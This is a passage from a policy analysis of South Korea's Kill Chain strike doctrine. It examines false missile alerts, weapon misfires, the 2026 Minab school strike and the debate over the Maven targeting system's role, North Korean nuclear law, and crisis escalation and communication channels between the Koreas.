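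By about 8.10, three minutes after the alert, a state official had checked with Pacific Command and learned that no missile was coming. The correction did not reach phones until 8.45, because the agency had no cancellation message ready and staff thought they might need federal approval to send one.

Three days later, staff at the Japanese broadcaster NHK accidentally sent an alert through its app and website saying North Korea appeared to have fired a missile. The government's J-Alert network had sent nothing, and NHK corrected itself within five minutes.

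J-Alert's mistakes have come during real launches. On 4 October 2022 it warned northern Japan about a missile that did fly over, but it also warned Tokyo's remote islands, far from the missile's path. On 3 November it reported that another missile had crossed Japan, when radars had lost it over the sea. On 13 April 2023 it told people in Hokkaido to take cover from a missile that might land there within minutes, and then withdrew the warning. Officials defended that alert because a radar had briefly produced a track leading to Hokkaido and they could not wait to check it. That is a reasonable argument for sending people indoors, since a false warning does little harm, but not for firing a weapon on the same evidence.

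A badly worded instruction led to a false alarm in Seoul on 31 May 2023. North Korea launched a satellite rocket southwards over the Yellow Sea at about 6.29 a.m. South Korea's interior ministry warned an island near the path and told areas that had not received the warning to issue their own. A Seoul city official thought this included the capital and could not reach the ministry by phone to check. At 6.41 the city told residents to prepare to evacuate, without saying why or where to go. The alert would also have been too late in a real attack, because a missile fired at Seoul from 150 kilometres away at the same time as the rocket would have landed about eight minutes before the message arrived.

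| Alert | Mistake | Time to correction | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii, January 2018 | Officer took a drill for an attack | 38 minutes | Two people must send each alert; cancellation message kept ready |
| NHK, January 2018 | Staff sent an alert by accident | 5 minutes | NHK apologised |
| J-Alert, November 2022 | Reported a missile crossing Japan that had not | About an hour | Government worked on faster alerts |
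| J-Alert, April 2023 | Warned Hokkaido on the basis of a brief radar track | About 20 minutes | Government defended the alert |
| Seoul, May 2023 | City misread an instruction | 22 minutes | Clearer standard messages |

Newer alert systems can fail in similar ways. In January 2025, a wildfire evacuation warning meant for one area of Los Angeles County went to almost ten million people. The correction took about 20 minutes.

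### Missiles and bombs that went astray

On the night of 4 October 2022, South Korea fired a Hyunmoo-2C ballistic missile from an air base near Gangneung, on the east coast, in response to North Korea's launch over Japan that morning. The missile flew the wrong way and crashed on the base, about a kilometre behind the launcher. Its propellant burned, but the warhead did not explode and nobody was hurt. Residents who saw the flames feared that war had begun. The military told them nothing until the next morning, about eight hours later, when it apologised and opened an investigation.

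The allies went ahead with the response nearly two hours after the crash, each firing two ATACMS, an American short-range missile. The South Korean military later disclosed that it had lost contact with one of its two in flight. Together with the crash and the Hyunmoo-2 that fell into the sea in September 2017, this makes three failures in a handful of well-known responses. The military has also fired many missiles without trouble, so these cases don't show how often its missiles fail.

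The misfires on record show that Kill Chain has to allow for a missile that fails. If one missile in ten fails and commanders fire two at each launcher, the chance that both fail is one in 100, as long as they don't share a fault. That would take 500 missiles for the 250 launchers Kim displayed in 2024. Commanders could instead fire one missile and keep another ready. If they noticed a failure within a minute, they would have to order the first shot a minute earlier to leave time for the second. For a launcher exposed for 12 minutes, that would cut the decision window from 6.6 minutes to 5.6. A two-hour gap between the failure and the next shot, as at Gangneung, would be far too long.

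A weapon can also work correctly but hit the wrong place because someone entered the wrong coordinates. On 6 March 2025, two South Korean KF-16 fighters on an exercise dropped eight bombs on a village in Pocheon, about 25 kilometres south of the DMZ, and injured dozens of people. The lead pilot had entered 00 instead of 05 for the minutes of latitude. One minute of latitude is 1.85 kilometres, so the error moved the target about nine kilometres south.

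The pilot had several chances to notice that the coordinates were wrong. The planning software calculated a ground height of about 500 feet for them, but his flight plan gave about 2,000 feet, and he typed in the planned height. On the approach he thought the land looked different from what he remembered, but he trusted the navigation data and reported seeing the target when he had not. The second pilot had the right coordinates, but he was concentrating on keeping formation and released his bombs with the leader.

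The air force took about 100 minutes to confirm publicly that the bombs were its own. It suspended live-fire training, added coordinate checks before release and removed two commanders from their posts. Six weeks later, the pilot of a light attack aircraft accidentally touched the emergency release while adjusting a heating vent, dropping two gun pods on a mountainside.

Under Kill Chain, a data link could send coordinates straight to the weapon, which would prevent typing errors like the one at Pocheon. But if the coordinates were wrong at the source, the link would send them just as quickly, and there might be no pilot close enough to see that the ground looked wrong.

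### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two American Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had just learned that war had begun and were calling parents to collect their children. The missiles seem to have hit their intended target, so the mistake was that planners had misidentified the building.

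The school stood on land that had once been part of a neighbouring Revolutionary Guards navy base. The New York Times (2026) established from satellite images that a fence separated the two by 2016. The school also gained three public entrances and a sports field painted on the asphalt. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which maintains the US military's target database, still labelled the building as military, and officers at Central Command used that data to set the missiles' coordinates. One source told the Washington Post that the building was listed as a factory on the approved target list, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list*.

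Planners had far more time for this target than they would have for a launcher. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, explains that the compound would have been a deliberate target, chosen in advance from a list that the US had compiled over decades and military lawyers examine. Reviewers normally recheck such targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Even 24 hours is more than 200 times the 6.6 minutes in the launcher example. The fence had been visible for about ten years.

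The number of targets removed much of that advantage. The US struck more than 1,000 in the first 24 hours, and three people familiar with the vetting process told the Post that older targets may not have been rechecked. But rechecking them was probably possible. At 15 minutes each, rechecking 1,000 targets would take 250 hours, or one eight-hour shift for 32 people. The New York Times reports that the intelligence agencies have dozens or even hundreds of analysts at the combatant commands. Some targets would have needed much longer than 15 minutes, but comparing an old image of the school with a new one probably would not have.

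### Warnings that went nowhere

*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation which found that an analyst spotted the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main database. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) cites a CNN source who said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes but that the findings never reached the database. The two reports may well describe the same record. According to The Decoder, the DIA was also late in switching database systems.

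CNN's sources described a more deliberate failure. The platform that staff used to prepare targets displayed repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, and three people said that officials bypassed the warnings for "expediency". The sources said this contributed directly to the strike. If they are right, connecting the analyst's note to the database would not have helped unless someone had read it.

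Erfan reports that the military had also cut Central Command's civilian-harm team from ten people to one, and that no civilian-harm specialist reviewed the site. An internet search might have been enough to identify the school, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

The New York Times compares the strike with the American bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, which killed three people. The CIA had used old maps and mistaken the embassy for a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. An intelligence officer had doubted the target beforehand, but the bombing went ahead.

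### The dispute over AI's part

The Arms Control Association reported that critics quickly blamed targeting errors in Iran on too much reliance on AI. But in the first accounts from inside the government, officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, and Albergotti's sources blamed the people who compile target lists. Those sources suggested that AI might have caught the mistake because it can compare more images and documents than human reviewers.

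By September, people involved in the Pentagon's internal review were attributing a larger role in the Minab strike to AI. According to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), they told Bloomberg that military records still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guards facility, that the Maven Smart System then recommended it as a first-day target, and that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Erfan reports that some had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, and it did not. He writes in his headline that the Pentagon blames AI, but in the article he also lists outdated intelligence and staff cuts as causes.

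These accounts conflict on whether the software warned anyone. CNN's sources said officials ignored warnings in the target-development platform, while Bloomberg's said Maven failed to flag the problem. Both could be true if the platform attached a general warning to every old record but nothing drew attention to this school in particular, because people soon learn to dismiss a warning that appears on thousands of targets.

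Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data and that no evidence showed its software was at fault. The error probably did start in the data, since the fence was there before the Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017. A former senior defence official told the Post that the site would probably have been on a target list anyway. So the US might have hit the school without Maven. But Maven made it easier to strike 1,000 targets in a day, and staff seem to have taken the lack of an alert to mean that someone had checked.

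David Petraeus, a retired general who once led Central Command, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. Nobody seriously disputes this, but it doesn't establish how closely that person examined the site. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, holds the Pentagon responsible. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, studied early American use of AI targeting in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm to civilians.

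### The dead and the investigation

Iranian officials first put the death toll at 175 or more. State media reported 168 children and 14 teachers dead, 182 in all, and an American official said at least 165. In April the prosecutor in Minab lowered the official count from 168 to 156, including an unborn child. The monitoring group Airwars (2026) has identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission gives the same two numbers. The lower figures are probably the most accurate because they followed DNA tests and months of matching names. In the first weeks, an Iranian parliamentary spokesman said about 40 per cent of the bodies had at first been impossible to identify.

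The military worked out what had happened well before it explained it. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that an American official told the Associated Press the military had evidence almost immediately that the site had been struck. One of CNN's sources said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened. President Trump nevertheless said in March that Iran was responsible. By 11 March, a preliminary inquiry had found the US at fault. Michigan Public (2026) reported that a formal investigation would interview everyone involved, from the planners to those who fired.

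Investigators gave Central Command their findings in April, according to Egypt Independent. An official attributed the subsequent delay to failures that went back years and needed more study. In July, CNN reported that the Pentagon had put off the usual intelligence review (The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*), and lawmakers demanded the findings (Stewart and Ali (2026), *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defence Secretary Hegseth planned to hold the report until after the midterm elections of 3 November, although it had been almost complete for months (Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026)). The report still appears to be unpublished, so the causes described here come from leaks, many of them retold by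 partisan outlets.

The UN mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. It called the school "clearly identifiable" and said the failure to update the database "went beyond mere negligence". Anzalone (2026) writes in *UN Report* that the mission rejected the explanation that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident. This fits the leaked accounts, in which the US aimed at the building because it believed it was military. The State Department said it did not consider the report credible. The mission also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

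Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to Maven, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. The system can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. Staff use more public information and must do more to refresh planned targets before a strike. But Maven still cannot correct the official databases itself. If an analyst identifies a building as a school but nobody updates the main record, the error could reach the next target list.

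### A vehicle in Kabul

Crootof compares Minab with two earlier American mistakes in Afghanistan, one of which resembles a launcher hunt more closely. On 29 August 2021 the US military followed a white Toyota around Kabul by drone for about eight hours. Staff believed the driver was preparing to bomb the airport, where a suicide attack had killed 13 American troops and about 170 Afghans three days earlier. The driver worked for an aid group, and the strike killed ten civilians, including seven children.

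The team was tracking a moving vehicle in a tense political setting and thought an attack was imminent, conditions South Korean commanders might also face. It had about eight hours to watch, 40 times as long as a 12-minute exposure would allow. The extra time did not help, because staff interpreted ordinary errands, such as loading containers of water, as preparations for an attack. The recent bombing had raised their estimate of the danger before they saw the car. An air force review found that they had looked for evidence to confirm what they already believed, and that a child was visible on video about two minutes before the strike. It recommended assigning some staff to argue against the identification. The Pentagon admitted the mistake 19 days after the strike.

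In October 2015, an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz and killed at least 42 people. The US military said the attack lasted 29 minutes. Hospital staff reached American officers by phone about ten minutes after it began, but the firing continued for almost 20 more. A missile with a flight time of 3.4 minutes would leave no time for such a call.

### What caught errors in time

The clearest cases of people catching a false alert come from the Cold War. On 9 November 1979, computers at the US air defence command displayed a large Soviet missile attack after someone had loaded a training scenario into the live system. Fighters took off, but within about six minutes staff had checked the satellites and radars directly and found no sign of an attack. The military later built a separate site for such tests. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system falsely detected five American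 missiles, probably because sunlight had reflected off clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, reported the alert as a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles. Ground radars later detected none.

In Hawaii, too, the answer came from a separate source, Pacific Command. In all three cases, people could check the alarm against independent sensors and wait a few minutes without losing their only chance to act. Petrov also already had a sensible idea of how a war would start. A South Korean president looking at a raised missile would have no comparable way to check the crew's intent, and the launcher might fire while he waited.

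Adding reviewers helps much less if they all consult the same record. If three people each catch 80 per cent of wrong targets and work from separate evidence, 0.8 per cent of the errors get past all three, but 20 per cent get through if they read the same database entry and miss the same errors. The review before Minab may have been closer to the second case. At Pocheon, the second pilot had separate and correct data, but the procedure did not require him to compare it with the leader's.

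The public record almost certainly leaves out many errors that someone caught quietly, and it lacks a count of correct alerts and strikes, so it cannot show how often Kill Chain would fail. South Korea could learn more by publishing, even in summary, how many false launch alarms its operations centres have had and how long staff took to dismiss them.

None of these cases tested the hardest judgement in South Korea's Kill Chain, which is whether a launcher crew is preparing to attack or only drilling. The Minab planners misidentified a building and the Kabul team misidentified a man, and later images or interviews could prove those errors. South Korea might identify a launcher correctly and hit it with a working missile, but still have attacked a crew on a drill.

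## How a strike on the wrong target could escalate

After a mistaken strike, the danger of a wider war would depend largely on what Pyongyang believed had happened. Outsiders can only infer how it would react from North Korea's laws, drills and weapons. Suppose South Korea fires one ballistic missile at a target 200 kilometres away, and it lands about 3.4 minutes later. If North Korean radar crews detect the missile, they have perhaps two or three minutes before impact. They can't tell whether it is heading for a lorry, a launcher or Kim Jong Un's headquarters, or whether hundreds more will follow.

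### What North Korean law says about an attack

North Korea's nuclear law of September 2022 allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack. Japan's NIDS quotes two of the triggers: a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on the leadership or the nuclear command, and "a fatal military attack against important strategic objects of the state". The law also covers attacks that the North judges to be imminent. Kim alone decides on nuclear use unless an enemy attack endangers his command and control. In that case, a nuclear strike follows "automatically and immediately" under a plan made in advance, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. The law's wording seems to leave Kim to decide whether a single launcher counts as a strategic object.

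### Four errors as Pyongyang might see them

If the missile hits a decoy, North Korea loses almost nothing and learns that the decoy worked. If it hits a bus, the first reports will be of civilians killed on an ordinary road. Pyongyang would not know in either case that South Korean staff thought they had found a loaded launcher, and it might think the missile was aimed at something more important nearby. Kim would probably go to a shelter and order his launchers to scatter, and he might fire conventional weapons at the base the missile came from. A nuclear reply is less likely than after the other errors, because the North would still have its whole missile force.

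But dispersing the launchers could prompt a second South Korean strike. In the earlier example, dispersal raised the estimated chance of an attack from 10 to 25 per cent. After a mistaken strike, analysts in Seoul would expect retaliation and might put the chance at 50 per cent before any launcher moved. The same dispersal would then raise their estimate to 75 per cent.

A strike on a crew conducting a test would alarm Pyongyang more. Pyongyang would know that the crew had no order to attack, so it would see the destruction of a nuclear-capable launcher as unprovoked. It could not know whether Seoul had made an honest mistake or used the test as a pretext. Kim often watches launches, and if he was near this one, his commanders could interpret the strike as an attempt to kill him, which is one of the law's grounds for nuclear use. During a large drill, the North could also respond unusually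 fast because loaded missiles and their crews would already be in the open. Those crews might fire at South Korean air and missile bases within minutes.

Mistaking a conventional missile for a nuclear one could turn a limited fight into a much larger one. Suppose the two Koreas are exchanging artillery fire, and the North prepares to fire a conventional missile at an air base. South Korean staff, who usually can't tell which warhead a missile carries, fear a nuclear attack and strike a dozen launchers at once. Pyongyang knows its missile was conventional but doesn't know that Seoul thought otherwise, so it believes the South has started destroying its missile force over a border clash. It might fire its other conventional missiles before they are destroyed, or move nuclear ones out of storage. Pyongyang could at least be sure that a South Korean missile was conventional, because South Korea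 has no nuclear weapons, but it could be less sure about an American one.

Firing at a real launcher and missing is probably the most dangerous error in the first few minutes. The crew has a missile ready and has just seen an explosion nearby. If Seoul noticed the miss within a minute and fired again at once, the second missile would land about 4.4 minutes after the first. The crew would expect another strike without knowing when it would come, and could fire a raised solid-fuel missile well before it landed. If the crew needed Pyongyang's permission, getting it might take too long, but a crew that already had permission would have no reason to wait. Even a crew that had come out for a drill might receive an order to attack.

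Destroying the launcher would remove little of the threat. If North Korea has 250 short-range launchers with four missiles each, the loss of one would leave it with 996 missiles and give Kim Jong Un a reason to use them.

### Why both sides might fire early

In a 2021 article, Bowers and Hiim argue that Kill Chain could weaken crisis stability even if Seoul never meant to strike without cause. A crisis is stable if neither side has much reason to fear a first strike or to launch one. North Korean leaders might fear that Seoul had misread their intentions and was about to destroy their missiles, and conclude that they had to use the missiles or lose them. Firing first would invite devastating American retaliation, so they would do it only in desperation. They might then strike South Korea but hold back their longer-range missiles, hoping that the threat to American cities would keep the United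 States from retaliating.

A simple model shows when waiting stops looking safer. Let *F* be the cost to North Korea of a war in which it fires first, and *S* the cost of a war in which the South does. Count peace as zero. Firing first then costs less on average than waiting only if

chance of being struck first > *F*/*S*

With illustrative values of 80 for *F* and 100 for *S*, Pyongyang would have to be more than 80 per cent sure that a strike was coming. If it expected a first strike to kill its leaders and destroy most of its missiles, *S* might be 160, and the threshold would fall to 50 per cent. If most of its missiles would survive in tunnels, *S* might be only 82, and the threshold would be about 98 per cent. The model shows why a government with well-protected missiles has less to lose by waiting, even though a frightened leader with three minutes to decide would not work out ratios.

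South Korea faces the same choice, and being struck first could mean the destruction of its capital. Signs that South Korea may fire early lead North Korea to think a strike is more likely. That gives North Korea more reason to fire early, which in turn gives South Korea more to fear.

Bowers and Hiim warned that Kill Chain might push North Korea to authorise officers in advance to launch without an order from Kim, for example if they lost communications. The North could then still retaliate after a strike on Pyongyang. But a mistaken or disobedient officer could start a nuclear war, and the North's technical safeguards against unauthorised launches are probably crude. Bowers and Hiim saw a similar risk at sea, where South Korean forces might unknowingly attack a submarine carrying nuclear missiles.

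North Korea's publications since then fit the warning. When Kim presented the 2022 law, he cited Kill Chain as a sign that the situation was getting worse, according to Lincoln Daily News' *New N.Korea law outlines nuclear weapons use, including preemptive*. Ellen Kim (2022), in *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, warned that automating command at lower levels could make a crisis less stable. Article 89 of the constitution, which the North revised in March 2026, lets Kim Jong Un delegate authority over nuclear weapons to the state's nuclear command organisation.

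Analysts disagree about how much Article 89 changed. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026) calls it the first official mention of delegation and suggests it may be a response to Kill Chain and the threat against Kim. 38 North's *Quick Take* (2026) judges that such plans had most likely existed for years and that the article only made them public. 38 North's account is more convincing, because the automatic strike in the 2022 law would already have needed someone to order it if Kim were dead. Andrei Lankov, a historian at Kookmin University in Seoul, told reporters that "Iran was the wake-up call", according to The News. The killing of Iran's leaders may well have added urgency, but it came more than three years after the 2022 law.

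The automatic strike is especially dangerous after an error because officers could mistake a broken communications link for an attack on their leaders. South Korea's Kill Web includes jamming and cyber operations to prevent launches. If these operations cut a headquarters off from Kim just as a missile landed, its staff might reasonably conclude that his command was under attack. Whether they could then launch would depend on what Kim had authorised, and the Institute for the Study of War says it is unclear how willing he is to delegate in practice.

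### The 304 missiles at fixed sites

South Korea also has missiles that it might have to use early or lose. Decker Eveleth and Jeffrey Lewis revealed the KTSSM blockhouses in a 2026 article in the journal Survival and explained their calculations on Arms Control Wonk. They found the first site by matching official photographs of a general's visit with satellite images. A picture taken during construction showed how the blockhouses are divided into launch bays. They counted 38 bays at the three sites. Each bay has room for eight missiles, so the sites could hold 304, though some bays could be empty.

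They then estimated the chance that one North Korean warhead would destroy a whole site. Their results match a standard formula:

chance of destruction = 1 − 0.5^((*L*/*C*)²)

*L* is the lethal radius, the distance within which the blast destroys the building. *C* is the missile's accuracy, the distance from the aim point within which half of all shots land. Eveleth and Lewis use 80 metres for *C*. They think the blockhouses can withstand less than 30 pounds per square inch (psi) of blast pressure, about twice normal air pressure. They also considered a much stronger building.

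| Warhead | Blast the building withstands | Lethal radius | Chance of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 kilotons | 30 psi | 420 m | Over 99.99% |
| 10 kilotons | 200 psi | 180 m | 97% |
| 1 kiloton | 30 psi | 196 m | 98% |
| 1 kiloton | 200 psi | 82 m | 52% |

These figures assume that the missile works and that nobody intercepts it. If one missile in ten failed and interceptors stopped 30 per cent of the others, a ten-kiloton warhead's chance of success would fall to about 63 per cent. North Korea would then need three warheads per site, or nine in all, for a 95 per cent chance of success at each. Han (2026), in *North Korea’s Nuclear Doctrine*, cites estimates of 60 to 100 North Korean warheads, so Pyongyang could probably spare nine to eliminate 304 missiles.

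This vulnerability is the main reason Eveleth and Lewis think Seoul probably means to fire the missiles first. They also cite the chairman of South Korea's Joint Chiefs of Staff, who said the missiles let the South "proactively respond" to the North's long-range artillery. They think South Korean officers use that phrase as a euphemism for preemption.

Shin Seung-ki denies this, saying the missiles are for use after deterrence has failed. Eveleth and Lewis call his denial nonsensical. That goes too far, because the missiles could still be useful in a war that began with artillery fire. But Shin does not explain how they would survive if the North started the war with nuclear weapons.

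His distinction would do little to reassure Pyongyang in a crisis, because North Korea can't inspect Seoul's war plans and can see that the missiles are unlikely to survive a nuclear attack. One version of the KTSSM can reach Pyongyang from these sites, and the military removed details from its photographs that might have shown which version is inside. Eveleth and Lewis add that North Korea's plans depend on using nuclear weapons first, while Kim is alive to give the order. Stronger concrete would hardly help, since even a building that withstands 200 psi would probably not survive a ten-kiloton warhead. Putting the missiles on scattered vehicles would do more to let Seoul wait.

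### The case for conventional strike forces

In *South Korea's Conventional Forces Buildup* (2021), the South Korean officers Lee and Ham replied to Bowers and Hiim that South Korea's conventional forces make war less likely. North Korea gains less from threatening a nuclear attack if the South might destroy the missiles, intercept them or retaliate against the leaders who ordered the attack. Conventional forces also give Seoul a way to respond to smaller attacks that the North might carry out if it expected its nuclear weapons to deter Washington from intervening.

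Lee and Ham think the fear of a South Korean first strike is overstated. They argue that Seoul has no incentive to act without consulting Washington, and that a strike that risked nuclear retaliation would be almost unimaginably costly for an open economy. If each side can do terrible damage no matter who strikes first, neither gains by striking first, and *F* and *S* in the model above would be nearly equal. They also oppose unilateral cuts to South Korea's forces, because Seoul could offer those cuts in exchange for reductions in the North's.

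Their reply is convincing about a deliberate, unprovoked strike but less so about a mistaken one. A president who believes that a nuclear missile will launch in six minutes no longer thinks he is choosing between war and peace, and he may not have time to consult Washington. Lee and Ham also describe an allied strategy that assumes only Kim can order the use of nuclear weapons. North Korea's 2022 law and 2026 constitution have made that assumption less safe.

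Seitz and Sukin (2025) argue in *Deemphasizing Nuclear Weapons in Nuclear Deterrence* that the United States and its Asian allies should rely mainly on conventional weapons that can destroy an enemy's nuclear forces, with American nuclear weapons in the background. Allies could then contribute more to their own defence and would have less reason to fear being drawn into a nuclear war or to build nuclear weapons themselves. Much of their argument concerns China. Their case is a good reason to prefer conventional threats to nuclear ones, but a North Korean commander who is about to lose his missiles has the same incentive to fire them whether the incoming weapon is conventional or nuclear.

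In *Lousy Deterrence Options on the Korean Peninsula*, Bowers and Hiim (2024) later conceded to their critics that South Korea's weapons have significant value in deterring conventional war, and that supporters can legitimately argue that the weapons create doubt in Pyongyang and could limit the damage from an attack. But they thought the North's growing arsenal had made Kill Chain almost impossible to carry out against nuclear forces, and they called the 2022 law an entirely predictable response to Seoul's threats against North Korean leaders. They concluded that American nuclear protection was the least bad option for South Korea.

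Both sides could be right, because strike forces might make crises rarer but each crisis more dangerous. Suppose the chance of a severe crisis in a decade is 10 per cent and the chance that it turns nuclear is 5 per cent, for a total risk of 0.5 per cent. If Kill Chain halved the chance of a crisis but tripled the chance that one turned nuclear, the total risk would rise to 0.75 per cent. If it halved the chance of a crisis but raised the chance that one turned nuclear to only 8 per cent, the total risk would fall to 0.4 per cent. Nobody has the evidence to measure either effect. Seoul can still reduce the danger within a crisis without giving up the weapons, for instance by moving missiles out of vulnerable sites and planning its response to an error.

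### Which channels still work

The two Koreas have no working hotlines. President Lee said in June 2026 that they no longer had any working channel, even for emergencies (Xinhua, *S. Korea says all communication channels with DPRK cut off*, 2026). In October, a South Korean defence ministry spokeswoman said the two sides' reliance on public statements showed that all official military hotlines were severed (Xinhua, *S. Korea urges DPRK to return to dialogue*, 2026). The next day, the ministry had to offer the North military talks through another public statement (Park, *Seoul again proposes talks with North Korea on border lines*, 2026).

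North Korea has often stopped answering hotline calls when tension rose. Sang-Min Kim reports in *Inter-Korean Hotlines Go Cold* (2021) that it ignored Seoul's calls in August 2021 after the allies decided to go ahead with an annual exercise.

The UN Command's line to the North Korean army at the border village of Panmunjom has lasted better. The Statesman reports that the command kept this "pink phone" open around the clock, tested it twice a day and passed 86 messages over it in one year. The Nautilus Institute's *HOTLINE BETWEEN TWO KOREAS* (2021) notes that the North kept the line when it cut off contact with the South. But the line has failed before. The Asia Business Daily's *Inter-Korean Military Communication Lines and Naval Hotline Operating Normally* mentions that it was restored in July 2018.

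In 2023, Washington was trying to reach Pyongyang about an American soldier who had run across the border. Hyung-jin Kim of the Associated Press listed two other channels at the time, North Korea's mission in New York and Swedish diplomats. The North did not reply at first.

| Channel | Latest public evidence | Possible use after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Lines between the two Koreas | Cut, by Seoul's account in June and October 2026 | None |
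| UN Command phone | Probably carried the North's call of October 2024; unconfirmed for 2026 | A short military message |
| North Korea's mission in New York | Probably delivered the North's letter to the Security Council in autumn 2026 | A message from Washington, perhaps within hours |
| Swedish diplomats | A possible channel in 2023; unconfirmed for 2026 | A slower message from Washington |
| Public statements | Both governments used them in October 2026 | Fast, but hard to retract |

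Even a working phone line would rarely affect the first reaction, because the message would probably reach Kim after the missile had landed. Bowers and Hiim add that leaders who expect to be targets may avoid communicating, because a call could reveal where they are. Seoul's threat to kill North Korea's leaders therefore makes it harder to reach them after a mistake.

### Admission, pause and outside help

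A pause in firing could do more than a message to persuade Pyongyang that the strike was a mistake, because a government planning a larger attack might also claim to have made one. Suppose Pyongyang at first sees a 50 per cent chance that the strike has begun a campaign to disarm it. Such a campaign would have to hit hundreds of targets quickly, so assume that it would cause more explosions within ten minutes 95 per cent of the time, and that an isolated error would be followed by none. Ten minutes without another explosion would then cut Pyongyang's estimate to about 5 per cent.

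The pause works only if North Korea waits too, and Seoul would have to accept that other launchers might fire in the meantime. It also conflicts with Kill Chain's need for a quick second shot after a miss, because Pyongyang would expect a second explosion in a disarming campaign. If Seoul had struck 50 launchers on the same mistaken warning, a pause would be much less convincing. Bowers and Hiim doubt that South Korea could ever make such a large strike look limited.

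A prompt admission would help to explain the pause, but South Korean officials might not know at once that they had made a mistake, as the delay after the Pocheon bombing suggests. They could still say immediately that they had fired one missile at a vehicle they believed was about to launch, and that no other strike was under way. They could agree on the wording in peacetime, so staff would only have to fill in the time and place. If the statement prevented a war, that would far outweigh the exposure to reparations claims that government lawyers might object to, and North Korea would know where the missile had come from anyway.

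Third parties would probably be too slow to establish what happened within the first hour. *UNC confirms armistice violation as military demands NK apology* (Bahk, 2026) reports that the UN Command and the South Korean military began a joint investigation six days after the mine explosion in the DMZ on 21 September 2026, and announced on 30 September that North Korea had violated the armistice. That was quick for an investigation. North Korea still called the findings fabricated, and it would be no more likely to trust the American-led command if it cleared Seoul of attacking on purpose.

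In November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, urged the two Koreas to restore contact, including between their militaries, to avoid accidents and miscalculations, according to The Korea Times' *UN chief calls for restoration of inter-Korean communication channels amid DMZ tensions* (2026). Political conditions for restoring contact are unfavourable. The constitution that North Korea put online that month no longer mentions reunification, and Edward Howell, an Oxford lecturer quoted in Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026), thinks the North can use the change to portray the South as an aggressor.

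China and Russia have embassies in Pyongyang, and Kim would probably trust a message from them more than one from Seoul. Han describes the North's treaty with Russia as a military alliance in practice, so Moscow might also feel obliged to take the North's side. Either government could help arrange a ceasefire over the following hours or days if no commander had used nuclear weapons by then.
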